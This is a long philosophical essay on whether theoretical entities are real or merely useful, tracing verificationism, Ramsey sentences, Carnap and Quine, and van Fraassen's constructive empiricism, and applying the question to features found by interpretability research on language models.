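# Nominalism and instrumentalism about theoretical entities: does "really there" mean only "useful to talk about"?

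## What is asked when we ask whether something is really there

People often explain what they observe by appealing to things that nobody observes directly. Physicists speak of electrons, and in everyday life people explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires. Philosophers call such things theoretical entities because people infer them with the help of a theory instead of seeing them. Scientific realism is the view that successful theories should be read literally and give knowledge of unobserved things. Instrumentalism is the view that theories are tools for prediction and control, which can succeed even if their unobserved entities do not exist. Astronomers had a version of this argument in the sixteenth century, over the circles they used to calculate the motions of the planets. It now also arises in research on artificial neural networks, where people report finding "features"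 that stand for bridges, errors in code or deception.

Some theoretical entities later became visible. In the late nineteenth century, when scientists knew of nothing smaller than bacteria, Dmitry Ivanovsky passed sap from diseased tobacco plants through porcelain filters that trap bacteria. The filtered sap still infected healthy plants, according to *From Contagium vivum fluidum to Riboviria*, a history of virus classification. According to *Getting Hold of the Tobamovirus Particle*, Martinus Beijerinck got the same result and in 1898 inferred a new kind of infectious agent, which he wrongly thought was a living fluid. Virus particles became visible only after the invention of the electron microscope in 1931.

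Many eighteenth-century chemists held that heat is a weightless fluid, caloric, that flows from hot bodies to cold ones. Sadi Carnot still relied on caloric in his 1824 analysis of heat engines, and the analysis was good even though caloric does not exist.

A centre of gravity fits neither pattern. An engineer calculates it to find out whether a loaded lorry will tip over, but nobody expects to see one under a microscope, and a ring's centre of gravity lies in the empty space in the middle. Yet engineers are not mistaken about centres of gravity in the way that Carnot was mistaken about caloric. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and much of the dispute about beliefs is over whether that comparison is fair.

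The newest case comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe a feature inside the model that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and that they could turn up or down. It is not obvious which of the older cases this one resembles.

### Three questions in one

"Is it really there?" can be a question about meaning, about evidence or about what makes a statement true. Grover Maxwell, a realist philosopher of science, invented a story in *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962) that helps to distinguish these questions. Before microscopes exist, a scientist named Jones conjectures that tiny unseen bugs, which he calls "crobes", carry diseases from person to person. He persuades people to avoid the sick and to heat or chemically treat whatever the sick have touched, and within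 ten years the death rate falls by 40 per cent. Philosophers then argue about what Jones has discovered.

A realist takes the sentence "There are crobes on this towel" to mean that there are very small organisms on the towel. Some of Maxwell's philosophers, who call themselves instrumentalists, reply that the sentence means nothing by itself. They treat it as a string of marks from which, with the right rules, one can predict who will fall ill, and they see no more sense in asking what crobes are like than in asking what a hammer refers to. This is the traditional form of instrumentalism in the philosophy of science, a view about what such sentences mean.

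Others in the story do give the sentence a meaning. They translate it to mean that a person who handles the towel without precautions will probably catch the disease, that a person who handles it after heating probably will not, and so on, perhaps without end. Anjan Chakravartty's *Scientific Realism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how the logical empiricists of the early twentieth century similarly tied terms for unobservable things to terms for observable ones, so that "electron" might mean a white streak in a cloud chamber. The translators' proposal is close to verificationism, the view that a claim has factual meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it. A verificationist can still accept that crobes exist, because if the observations come out as the translation requires, the sentence is true and there are crobes on the towel.

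Even if everyone agrees to read Jones literally, we can still ask whether the falling death rate is a good reason to believe him. The main source of doubt is underdetermination, which occurs when the evidence fits two or more incompatible theories equally well. Ivanovsky and Beijerinck faced this problem for a time. From similar filter experiments, Ivanovsky concluded that a bacterium caused the tobacco disease, while Beijerinck concluded that the cause was something new.

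The classic example comes from astronomy. Ptolemy calculated the paths of the planets with circles riding on circles, but a model built on a single off-centre moving circle could give the same appearances, and he was content with any model that did. Psillos (2022), in *Re-inflating the Realism-Instrumentalism Controversy*, quotes the unsigned preface that the theologian Andreas Osiander added to Copernicus's book in 1543. Osiander wrote that "these hypotheses need not be true nor even probable" so long as the calculations agree with the observations, because an astronomer cannot attain the true causes. Psillos thinks this is a much stronger claim than the ancient astronomers made, since many of them left the choice between models to physics and did not think it was impossible to make. Newton's dynamics eventually settled which body goes round which.

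People who answer the question about evidence cautiously are also called "instrumentalists". The best-known is Bas van Fraassen, whose constructive empiricism is the view that accepting a theory requires believing only what it says about observable things. He reads claims about electrons literally, as true or false, but neither believes nor disbelieves them. Chakravartty notes that some writers call this a form of instrumentalism, although van Fraassen sides with the realists on the question of meaning. Dupre (2022), in *Realism and Observation*, uses "instrumentalism" only for the claim that science does not aim to find the truth about unobservable things, and "empiricism" for the claim that nobody is justified in believing what science says about them. The two claims are logically independent, though van Fraassen holds both.

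The last question is the easiest to overlook. If the sentence is meaningful and the evidence is as good as it could be, does anything make it true besides the usefulness of talking this way? Realists answer that the organisms do. One way to answer no is to treat crobes as useful fictions, which Psillos takes to be the core of instrumentalism. On his account, instrumentalists deny that the unobserved entities exist but hold that science cannot do without talk of them.

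The second half of that account separates the instrumentalist from the eliminativist. Eliminativists about a vocabulary hold that its entities do not exist and that people could replace the vocabulary. Physicists eliminated caloric, and eliminativists about belief expect neuroscience to do the same for beliefs. Maxwell's story also includes a psychologist, Pelter, whose followers grant that crobes may well exist but insist that medicine would have progressed faster if researchers had looked for regularities among observable things and left crobes out. So a person can think an entity is useful without thinking it exists, and the reverse.

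John Dewey, who coined the word "instrumentalism", gave another answer. Henne (2023), in *John Dewey*, reads him as defining truth as warranted assertibility, so a judgment is true when an inquiry has ended by warranting it. The propositions people use during the inquiry are tools. A doctor trying to find out whether a patient has malaria uses "this patient has jaundice" as a means to an answer, and in that inquiry Dewey would call the proposition effective or ineffective, not true or false. It is judged by whether it helps solve the problem at hand, not by whether it is convenient to believe. Henne argues that Dewey's view is fully compatible with realism about atoms and electrons.

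So the word "instrumentalist" covers people who deny that there are electrons, people who suspend judgement, and the man who coined the term, who did not dispute that electrons exist. Psillos offers a useful test: an instrumentalist really disagrees with a realist only if he claims that theories are *nothing but* instruments for prediction and control. Realists agree that theories are such instruments, and they expect them to be, since a theory that is right about unseen causes should also be right about their visible effects.

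### Where observation stops

Several of these positions depend on a distinction between what people observe and what they infer. An observation term is a word that people habitually use in non-inferential reports, which are reports they do not infer from other claims. Someone who looks up and says "it's raining" makes such a report, and it would normally be odd to ask them for evidence. By this standard, "rain" is an observation term and "electron" usually is not.

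The line between what we observe and what we infer is not fixed, however. Carnap (1966) remarks that physicists count the current in a wire as observable because reading an ammeter is so simple and well established, and that no sharp boundary separates direct perception from elaborate measurement. Maxwell makes the same point with a series of cases, from looking through a vacuum to looking through a windowpane, spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope and then a strong one. There is no step at which a person stops seeing the thing and starts inferring it. He concludes that almost any descriptive term could become an observation term, given new instruments or sense organs, and that a line that shifts with our purposes cannot separate what exists from what does not. This is a strong argument against saying that viruses began to exist, or became more real, when someone built an electron microscope.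 It is a weaker argument against van Fraassen's kind of caution, which is about what to believe.

### Two things called nominalism

In its general sense, nominalism is the denial that universals or abstract objects exist. On this view there are red things, but no further thing, redness, that they all share, and there are no numbers. A nominalist of this sort can consistently believe in electrons, because electrons, if they exist, are particular things with places and effects. Nominalism is irrelevant to whether viruses or caloric exist, though it may matter for centres of gravity, which look rather like abstract objects.

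The nominalism that matters for theoretical entities is the view that language determines how things are sorted into kinds. Whether a virus counts as alive depends in part on how biologists choose to use the word "alive", but no one's choice of words affects whether something in the sap gets through the porcelain and sickens the next plant. Realists themselves disagree about how much of this sorting is conventional. Chakravartty reports that Psillos, in earlier work, tied realism to a mind-independent structure of natural kinds, while Chakravartty himself thinks that people often group mind-independent properties by convention.

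Accepting some convention in classification therefore does not commit anyone to instrumentalism. Instrumentalism is harder to resist when the thing being classified has no obvious counterpart to the sap. Talk of beliefs is a vocabulary, a family of terms that people use together to describe, report and explain. If the classification comes from language, it is hard to say what "there are beliefs" adds to "talk of beliefs works well", which is the third question again.

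### What interpretability researchers do

A language model is a neural network, a program that turns pieces of text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each piece of text, called the activation, which can be thousands of numbers long in a large model. Anyone with access to the network can print out every number, so activations are not theoretical entities. But researchers have to infer how the numbers are organised, and they usually call a unit of that organisation a feature. A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction, that researchers take to stand for some property.

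As a toy example of a direction, suppose that activations have only two numbers and that the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. Projection measures how much of this feature an activation contains by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The activation (2, 1) gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, and the activation (4, −3) gives 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. The second activation has the larger first number but contains none of the feature, so looking at either number alone would mislead.

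The idea that concepts correspond to directions is itself a hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings. A companion hypothesis, superposition, is that networks represent more features than an activation has numbers, by using directions that are nearly at right angles.

Researchers look for directions in two main ways. If they already know which property interests them, they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. One simple method is to average the activations for texts that have the property and subtract the average for texts that lack it. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

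If researchers do not know in advance what to look for, they can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network, which learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions:

activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here the d's are the learned directions, b is a fixed offset, and each f is the amount of one direction, which is zero for most directions on any given text. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total of the f's, and the second penalty keeps the number of nonzero terms small. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million entries. People, or another language model, then name an entry by reading the texts on which it is most active and describing what they have in common.

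The toy example also shows why the dictionary matters. The activation (2, 1) is exactly two parts of the first direction and one part of the second, whether the directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) or (1, 0) and (0, 1). Training an SAE selects one dictionary based on how well it performs over a very large number of activations, given the penalties its designers chose.

The word "feature" now has two meanings. Templeton and colleagues use it both for the directions by which a network is supposed to represent concepts and for the units of the SAE they trained. By Barez and colleagues' definition, a feature must be "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the concept, so a match with texts is not enough.

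To test for causal relevance, researchers intervene by changing an activation while the network is running and seeing what follows. In the toy case, steering adds more of the direction, so three extra units turn (2, 1) into (3.8, 3.4) and raise the projection from 2 to 5. Ablation removes the direction, leaving (0.8, −0.6) and a projection of 0. Patching copies a value from another input, so (4, −3), which had none of the feature, receives the 2 units found in (2, 1) and becomes (5.2, −1.4). If the output then shifts towards the bridge, the direction has some influence on what the network does. If nothing happens after an ablation, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

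All three questions apply to the sentence "The model has a Golden Gate Bridge feature". It may mean only that one entry in a dictionary is active on texts about the bridge, or that the network itself represents the bridge. On either reading, we can ask how good the evidence is. Underdetermination is relevant again here. Barez and colleagues point out that several mechanisms can explain the same behaviour and fit all the observed causal relationships, and they leave open whether researchers should expect a single correct description. Someone satisfied with both the meaning and the evidence can still ask whether the sentence is true because of how the network is built, or whether "feature" is a word like "centre of gravity", which we use because it makes the calculation easier.

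## Verificationism: claims about the unobserved mean what would confirm them

The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in the 1920s and 1930s, thought people should find out what a claim means before arguing over whether it is true. Its members, the logical positivists, relied on the verification principle, under which a factual claim is meaningful only if some possible observation would count for or against it. They exempted logic and mathematics, whose sentences they took to be true by definition.

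In *Positivism and Realism* (1932), the group's leader, Moritz Schlick, argued that a claim tells us something about the world only if its truth would make a difference that someone could in principle check. Nobody at the time could see the far side of the moon, but the claim that it has a mountain 3,000 metres high made sense to him, because he could describe what would confirm it. He then imagined someone who claims that every electron contains a nucleus that never has any outside effects. If we ask this person what would be different without the nucleus, the only answer is "nothing", so Schlick considered the claim empty rather than false.

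He still counted atoms as real, and he thought astronomers could infer an unseen planet from disturbances in other orbits as certainly as if they had seen it as a spot of light in a telescope. He called a positivism that denied the reality of physical bodies "simply absurd". On his account, calling something real means saying that certain experiences will follow in a regular pattern under certain conditions.

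### Disputes that no observation could settle

Some disputes seem to disappear under this test. In *The Meaning Criterion*, part of a short book from 1928, Carnap imagined two geographers who travel to Africa to find out whether a legendary mountain exists. One is a realist and the other is an idealist, who thinks that only minds and their perceptions are real. They will agree about whether the mountain is there, where it is and how high it is. But if they argue over whether the mountain is real or only their perceptions of it are, neither can suggest an experiment that would settle it. Carnap concluded that both positions lack content. He guessed that the realist might be expressing a feeling, such as the sense that the mountain resists one's will.

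A. J. Ayer, who made these ideas famous in Britain, used a similar example in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). Experts who disagree about whether Goya painted a certain picture can look for signs of forgery, compare it with his accepted works, and check records from the time. If the same experts disagree about whether the picture is a set of ideas in God's mind, there is no evidence they can look for.

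The positivists' favourite example was Einstein's definition of simultaneity. Before Einstein, people assumed they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time. Einstein asked how anyone would find out, and he defined simultaneity by describing a method for checking it. Most physicists then gave up absolute simultaneity, although no experiment could prove that it did not exist. Schlick, in *Meaning and verification*, generalised from this case: "The meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification." He added that scientists and everyone else had always given their sentences meaning this way.

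An opponent can accept the lesson about simultaneity without going this far. Einstein's success shows that physicists should ask how they would measure a quantity, but it doesn't show that the quantity is nothing more than the measurement.

The physicist Percy Bridgman did take that further step in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), a book that Schlick admired. Bridgman's view, operationalism, is that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations people use to apply it. Surveyors can measure a field by laying rods end to end, but astronomers have to use light to measure the distance to a star. Because the operations differ, Bridgman held that there are, strictly speaking, two concepts of length. This protects physicists from assuming without evidence that the two methods will always agree. But where they do agree, most people would say it is because both measure the same thing,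 and a strict operationalist cannot say that.

### Writing the test down

The positivists needed an exact statement of the principle to use it against anyone. They began with observation statements, such as "this apple is red", which they thought people could check directly. (Wilfrid Sellars later attacked the idea that such statements can stand on their own.) They then had to specify how a meaningful sentence must relate to these statements.

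Hempel (1950), in *The Empiricist Criterion of Meaning*, described how versions of the verification criterion fail. If a sentence is meaningful only when some finite set of observation statements would prove it, then every law of nature is meaningless, because no finite number of cases proves "arsenic is poisonous". If observations must instead be able to refute the sentence, then "there is at least one unicorn" is meaningless, since no finite search rules unicorns out. Accepting either proof or refutation still excludes "for every substance there is a solvent", because we can neither check every substance nor try every possible solvent on one of them. *Verificationism* (2011), a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, adds that claims about electrons would fail as well, because observations give scientists reasons to posit electrons but do not entail that electrons exist.

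Ayer therefore proposed a weaker test. In his first edition, a sentence is meaningful if, together with some other premises, it entails an observation statement that those premises do not entail alone. This test is far too weak, because it admits nonsense such as "the Absolute is lazy", a mock claim about the all-embracing reality that some idealists believed in. Combined with the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white", the sentence entails "this is white", which the added premise does not entail alone.

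In the second edition (1946), Ayer restricted the extra premises. He required a meaningful factual statement to be either directly or indirectly verifiable. A statement is *directly verifiable* if it is an observation statement, or if together with observation statements it entails another observation statement that those statements do not entail alone. It is *indirectly verifiable* if together with other premises it entails a directly verifiable statement that those premises do not entail alone. Each of the other premises must be true by definition, directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable.

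The logician Alonzo Church broke this version in a two-page review, *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic* (1949). His proof needs three observation statements, none of which entails another. We can use "the towel is wet", "the bell is ringing" and "the apple is red", and build from them a strange sentence, B:

*Either the towel is not wet and the bell is ringing, or the apple is red and the Absolute is not lazy.*

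1. Combine B with "the towel is wet". This rules out the first half of B, so the second half is true and the apple is red. "The towel is wet" does not entail that alone, so B is directly verifiable.
2. Combine B with "the Absolute is lazy". This rules out the second half, so the bell is ringing.
3. If B alone does not entail that the bell is ringing, then "the Absolute is lazy" has added something, and it is indirectly verifiable.
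4. If B alone does entail it, then so does B's second half, "the apple is red and the Absolute is not lazy". The apple's being red does not entail that the bell is ringing, so "the Absolute is not lazy" must contribute, and it is directly verifiable.

So for any sentence, either it or its denial passes the test. As Hempel insisted, a sentence is meaningful if and only if its denial is, and the test therefore excludes no sentence as meaningless.

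Verificationists could reply that Church had refuted a definition, not the idea behind it. B is a contrived sentence, and the idle nucleus in the electron still seems as empty as before. Carnap later tried asking whether a term affects what a whole theory predicts, instead of testing sentences one at a time. Ayer still recommended the principle as a method, but he had already granted in 1946 that eliminating metaphysics would also require "detailed analyses of particular metaphysical arguments". I think this position is reasonable, but it is a big retreat from his hope of dismissing metaphysics all at once.

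Critics also asked whether the principle passes its own test. No observation seems to count for or against it, and it does not look true by definition. Ayer replied that it *is* a definition, one that picks out the sense in which people understand scientific hypotheses and common-sense statements. He admitted that others were free to define "meaning" differently. His version therefore escapes refutation, but only as a recommendation that a metaphysician can decline. Schlick replied that the principle is "no theory at all", only a description of how people actually give sentences meaning. That description is open to counterexamples, since people seem to understand the story about the electron's nucleus well enough to see that it has no observable effects.

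### Doing without theoretical terms

Ayer expected scientists to be able to supply a "dictionary" that turns statements about unobservable things into verifiable ones. The crobes in Maxwell's story, the unseen disease-carriers that Jones conjectured, show why such a dictionary is hard to write. Suppose that "this towel has crobes on it" means "if anyone handles this towel, that person falls ill". In the logic the positivists used, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. By this definition, a towel that burns before anyone handles it had crobes on it, and so does every other towel that nobody ever touches.

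The same problem affects all disposition terms, words for what a thing would do under certain conditions, such as "soluble" or "fragile". Many philosophers think that "believes" is partly such a word. In the 1930s Carnap proposed a looser kind of rule, the reduction sentence: if someone handles the towel, then it has crobes on it exactly when that person falls ill. This avoids the absurd result by leaving untouched towels undecided. We can cover more cases by adding a second rule, such as that if someone dips the towel in broth, it has crobes on it exactly when the broth turns cloudy. But the two rules together imply that both tests will give the same result on any towel that undergoes both. That is a factual claim that could be false, so the rules do more than say what the word means.

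Carnap accepted that observation terms give such words only part of their meaning, and that verificationists should demand tests instead of translations. One could also try to save the translation by saying that anyone who handled the towel *would* fall ill. This gives sensible answers about untouched towels, but it raises the question of what makes those answers true. A realist will say that their truth depends on what is on the towel.

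**Ramsey's method.** The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way in 1929 to remove theoretical terms without defining them. Consider a theory with two sentences:

- Every towel that a sick person has used has crobes on it.
- Everyone who handles a towel with crobes on it falls ill.

Join the sentences with "and", replace "has crobes on it" by "has X", and put "there is a property X such that" at the front:

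*There is a property X such that every towel that a sick person has used has X, and everyone who handles a towel with X falls ill.*

In symbols, with U for "a sick person has used it" and I for "everyone who handles it falls ill", this is

∃X [∀t (Ut → Xt) ∧ ∀t (Xt → It)].

The Ramsey sentence doesn't contain the word "crobes", but we can still deduce from it that everyone who handles a sick person's towel falls ill. In general, a theory's Ramsey sentence has the same observational consequences as the theory. According to Psillos, Carnap reinvented the method in the 1950s and was delighted with it. Carnap stressed that removing the word "electron" does not remove electrons. The Ramsey sentence still implies that *something* has all the properties physicists assign to them, but nobody has to explain what the word means.

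**Craig's theorem.** In 1951 the logician William Craig proved a result that seemed to remove even the "something". For any theory in standard first-order logic and any choice of its terms, there is a second theory whose theorems are exactly the first theory's theorems that contain only the chosen terms. If we choose only observation terms, the second theory has all the observational consequences of the first and never mentions anything unobserved.

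The method is ingenious but rather silly as science. A machine can list, one by one, all the sentences that follow from the original theory, and we can keep only those in observation terms. We would like to use these as the new axioms, but logicians require a mechanical test for whether a given sentence is an axiom. The list does not provide one, because a sentence that has not appeared after a million steps may appear later. Craig gets around this by writing the first sentence on the list once, the second twice joined by "and", the third three times, and so on. To check whether a sentence is an axiom, we count the repetitions, run the machine to that place on the list and see whether the sentence there is the one being repeated.

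The result is a theory with infinitely many axioms, however simple the original was, and we need the original theory to produce them. Psillos quotes Nelson Goodman, himself a critic of realism, who objected that a system in which every theorem has its own axiom does not integrate anything. Instrumentalists say the purpose of theories is economy of thought, so the new theory fails by their own standard.

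### The theoretician's dilemma

Craig's theorem still raised the question of why scientists need theoretical terms, if they can in principle do without them. In 1958 Hempel turned this question into an argument that theoretical terms are unnecessary, which he called the theoretician's dilemma. If the terms don't serve their purpose, scientists don't need them. If they do, they establish connections between observations, and scientists could state those connections directly instead.

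Hempel did not accept this conclusion. The argument assumes that theories serve only to *deduce* some observations from others, but scientists also use them to make probable inferences. In his example, "white phosphorus" is a theoretical term, and the theory is that white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, burns the skin and catches fire at about 30°C. A chemist who finds a lump with the first three properties will infer that it is probably white phosphorus, and so will keep it cool.

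We lose this inference if we apply Craig's method. Every sentence of the theory has the form "if something is white phosphorus, then …", and they would all be true if there were no white phosphorus. So the theory entails nothing about observable things except logical truths, and the Craig version is useless. The Ramsey sentence is no better, because a property that nothing has would satisfy it.

Psillos gives another example, from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Two particular rocks are lumps of uranium-235 that together exceed the critical mass. Nothing happened when people put rocks together in the past, so on that evidence alone, an explosion seems very unlikely if someone puts these two together. Someone who also takes atomic theory into account will expect one.

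Hempel's reply shows that scientists have good reason to keep theoretical terms, but it does not show that the entities exist, since someone who regards them as useful fictions also says science cannot do without them. A verificationist can agree with Hempel too, as long as the probable inferences end in something testable.

### Newman's objection

Ramsey's method has a worse problem, which the mathematician Max Newman had found in 1928, before Ramsey wrote. Newman was criticizing Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the unobserved world. Suppose a theory is that three unseen things stand in a line. If we remove the particular relation, we get "there is a relation that puts these three things in a line". But we can always find such a relation. If we list a spoon, the moon and the city of Paris in any order, the relation "comes earlier on this list" puts them in a line.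 The claim therefore amounts only to there being three things.

We can do the same with the crobes. Let X be the property of having been used by a sick person. Every towel that a sick person has used trivially has X. If everyone who handles such a towel falls ill, the second half of the Ramsey sentence is also true, and so is the whole sentence. It would be true even if there were nothing on the towels. More generally, if a theory fits all the observable facts and there are enough unobserved things, some properties and relations will make its Ramsey sentence true.

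Carnap's reading of Ramsey sentences comes close to accepting this. According to Psillos, Carnap wrote in 1963 that the variables could stand for numbers and classes of numbers instead of unobservable physical objects. The Ramsey sentence would still be a factual claim, because it would imply that observable events correspond to those numbers in a certain way. A verificationist can therefore welcome Newman's result as confirmation that a theory's factual content is its observable content, plus perhaps a claim about how many things there are. Psillos finds this position odd for an empiricist, since numbers and classes are no more observable than electrons.

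The other solution is to require that X be a physical property that actually makes people ill. This is much closer to what Jones meant. But we then need to explain how properties that have effects differ from arbitrary ones, and a verificationist who explains this in observation terms alone faces the translators' original problem again. I think Newman's objection succeeds against anyone who hoped that Ramsey sentences would preserve realism about electrons while avoiding questions about what "electron" means.

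### Carnap's frameworks and Quine's reply

Carnap's (1950) approach in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* did not require eliminating anything. People who want to talk about a new kind of thing introduce a linguistic framework, a set of new expressions with rules for using them. They can then ask *internal questions*, which they answer by following the framework's rules. "Did King Arthur actually live?" is internal to the framework of everyday things, and historians answer it with evidence. "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" is internal to the framework of numbers, and mathematicians answer it with a proof.

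An *external question* is about the framework as a whole, such as whether numbers exist at all. Within the framework, the answer is trivial, because "there are numbers" follows from "five is a number". Carnap thought that philosophers who had argued about it for centuries must mean something else, which they had never explained. For him, the only sensible question left was the practical one of whether to use the language. Simplicity and fruitfulness can be good reasons to use it, but the choice is not a belief that could be true or false. So the success of everyday talk about things only "makes it advisable to accept the thing language", and is not evidence that the world of things is real.

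This view is the clearest precursor of the idea that "really there" means only "useful to talk about", but it differs slightly. For Carnap, "there is an electron in this chamber" is true or false inside the framework depending on the evidence, and it could be false even if believing it were convenient. Usefulness matters only when people ask whether to speak of electrons at all. Psillos notes that Carnap, in a later edition of his 1966 book, proposed replacing the question "Are theoretical entities real?" with the question of whether to prefer a language of physics that contains theoretical terms.

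The American philosopher W. V. Quine replied to Carnap in 1951 that the distinction depends on an arbitrary choice of notation. If a language has special variables for numbers, "are there numbers?" means "is there anything for those variables to stand for?", and the answer looks trivial. If the language uses one kind of variable for everything, the same question means "are any of the things that exist numbers?", which has the same form as "are any swans black?"

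Carnap could answer that some truths still follow from the rules of a language while others depend on evidence. But Quine rejected that distinction too. When observations go wrong, scientists adjust their whole body of beliefs, and he saw no sharp line between changing the language and changing one's mind about the facts. The line is hard to draw even in one of Carnap's own examples. He said that if a ball really did move out of a sealed box at a séance, it might be advisable to describe space with four coordinates instead of three. That would seem to involve a discovery about space as well as a decision about language. We could also ask whether chemists changed only their language when they stopped talking about caloric.

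Quine thought that simplicity and predictive success are reasons to *believe* that there are electrons, just as they are reasons to believe in ordinary objects. For Carnap they were only reasons to adopt a way of speaking. Carnap's defence was that in a language we construct ourselves, we can write down which sentences are true by its rules, so the line between those sentences and the rest is as sharp as we make it. This works for formal languages, but it is much less clear that working physicists speak one.

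Most philosophers sided with Quine, though Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, argues that his criticisms leave Carnap's central points untouched. Stein (1989), in *Yes, but... Some Skeptical Remarks on Realism and Anti-Realism*, also thinks something valuable was lost. He asks what more a realist wants from a theory that already represents the phenomena correctly and adequately. The usual answer is that its terms should refer to real things. But logicians can add a theory of reference to almost any scientific theory, so that "'electron' refers to electrons" becomes a theorem, and an instrumentalist can accept this as one more instrument. If the realist means something stronger, Stein asks what it is and how anyone could tell whether it is true. Van Fraassen breaks with verificationism and answers that we understand what it would be for electrons to exist, but can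 still decline to believe that they do.

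## Constructive empiricism and later instrumentalism: using a theory without believing in its unobserved entities

Verificationists tried to limit what the word "electron" could mean. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen limited belief in electrons instead of the word's meaning. He thinks a physicist can use electron theory for a whole career without deciding whether it is true. *Constructive Empiricism* (2023), a book chapter that is very critical of van Fraassen, quotes him dismissing the work on Craig's theorem and Ramsey sentences as "solutions to purely self-generated problems".

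Van Fraassen describes realists as thinking that science aims at a literally true story about the world, and that accepting a theory means believing it. He thinks science aims only at empirical adequacy, which roughly means getting the observable things right, and that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate.

His example in *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001) is light. When someone switches on a lamp, we see the table and the walls, but it is less clear that we see the light. The physicist Arthur Zajonc built a box into which a lamp shines without lighting up the walls or anything inside. Anyone who looks in sees only blackness until a lever moves an object into the beam. The ancient atomists thought light was a stream of tiny particles. Aristotle thought that lighting a fire makes the air transparent, and that there is no such stream. Both theories could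 explain why we see the table. So a person can agree with everyone about lamps and tables and still be agnostic about whether light is a thing.

### What it takes to accept a theory

Van Fraassen thinks of a theory as a family of models, each of which is a complete way the world could be if the theory were true. Part of each model represents observable things. A theory is empirically adequate if it has at least one model whose observable part matches all the observable phenomena.

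Hricko, in *How to understand empirical adequacy as an aim of science*, explains this with van Fraassen's own example, Newtonian mechanics. Newton believed that bodies move through absolute space, but astronomers can observe only how they move relative to one another. Suppose that the sun is at rest in absolute space and the earth is moving at 30 kilometres per second. If both moved 1,000 kilometres per second faster in the direction of the earth's motion, the earth's speed would be 1,030, but its speed relative to the sun would still be 30, and Newton's laws would hold just as well. The theory that the sun is at rest and the theory that it is moving at 1,000 kilometres per second are therefore equally adequate, although at most one of them is true.

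The phenomena include every observable event in the history of the universe, whether or not anyone observes it. Believing that a theory is empirically adequate therefore goes far beyond the evidence. Hricko would require a theory to fit only what people actually observe at some time. If that were the whole aim of science, scientists could make it easier to achieve by observing less. Dupre quotes a joke by the philosopher Jerry Fodor that someone who only wants to predict their experiences should close their eyes, put their fingers in their ears and keep still. Hricko replies that scientists have several aims, none of which is primary.

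Acceptance also includes a commitment to work with the theory. Physicists who accept electron theory design experiments with it, describe new phenomena in its terms and expect new theories to be compatible with it. Van Fraassen thinks that a theory's beauty and its power to explain and unify are good reasons to work with it, but not to think it true. Believing it for those reasons would be like believing in angels only because the idea is comforting, which does not make angels any more likely to exist. Realists disagree, particularly about explanation, on which much of their case depends.

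Dupre doubts that scientists can always separate a theory's methods from belief in its unobserved entities. Many linguists hold that English sentences need an explicit subject, which is why "am hungry" sounds wrong. But English speakers often say "found it" or "hated it". The linguists keep the rule because they take it to describe a psychological system inside the speaker, and they attribute the missing subjects to something else, such as the wish to be brief. Dupre argues that sorting the data this way makes sense only to someone who believes in the hidden system. Van Fraassen could reply that accepting the theory already includes sorting the data in its terms. An agnostic could then do linguistics, but the reply would not explain why anyone should expect this sorting to work.

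*Constructive Empiricism* raises a more general problem. Van Fraassen says that evidence does not warrant concluding that a theory is true of unobservable things. But if evidence cannot support conclusions about what we have not observed, it cannot show that the theory is empirically adequate either. He could reply that believing a theory is adequate is safer than believing it is true, since a true theory must be adequate but an adequate theory may be false. By that reasoning, though, it would be safer still to believe only what people have already observed.

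Van Fraassen noticed this danger in 1980. His later answer was that evidence alone never warrants going beyond the evidence, and that rationality requires only that our opinions not undermine one another. The French mathematician Siméon Poisson believed that light consists of particles, and he tried to refute the wave theory with an experiment that ended up supporting it. Van Fraassen thinks Poisson could rationally believe in the particles or be agnostic about them. The chapter concludes that "constructive skepticism" would be a better name for the view. That seems fair, and it weakens van Fraassen's case against realists, because he can defend agnosticism about electrons only as a permissible choice, not as the view the evidence favours.

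### Windows and microscopes

Van Fraassen calls something observable if we would observe it with our unaided senses when it was present to us in the right circumstances. By this definition, viruses are unobservable, but Jupiter's moons are observable because an astronaut could see them from nearby, even though Galileo needed a telescope to find them.

Maxwell uses a series of cases, from looking through a windowpane to looking through spectacles and then a powerful microscope, to suggest that any line between the observable and the unobservable is arbitrary. His second series runs from a hydrogen molecule, which is far too small to see, through larger protein molecules to a diamond, a single molecule big enough to wear on a ring. He thinks it would be absurd to say that molecules become more real as they get bigger, but van Fraassen's line is about belief, not degrees of reality. Van Fraassen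 also replies that a distinction can be useful without being sharp. For example, some men are clearly bald even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald.

Van Fraassen also thinks that Maxwell treats different kinds of case as if they were the same. According to Hacking's *Microscopes*, van Fraassen's point is that we can open the window and look at the fir tree, or walk up to what we saw through binoculars, but we can't walk up to a blood platelet and see it with the naked eye.

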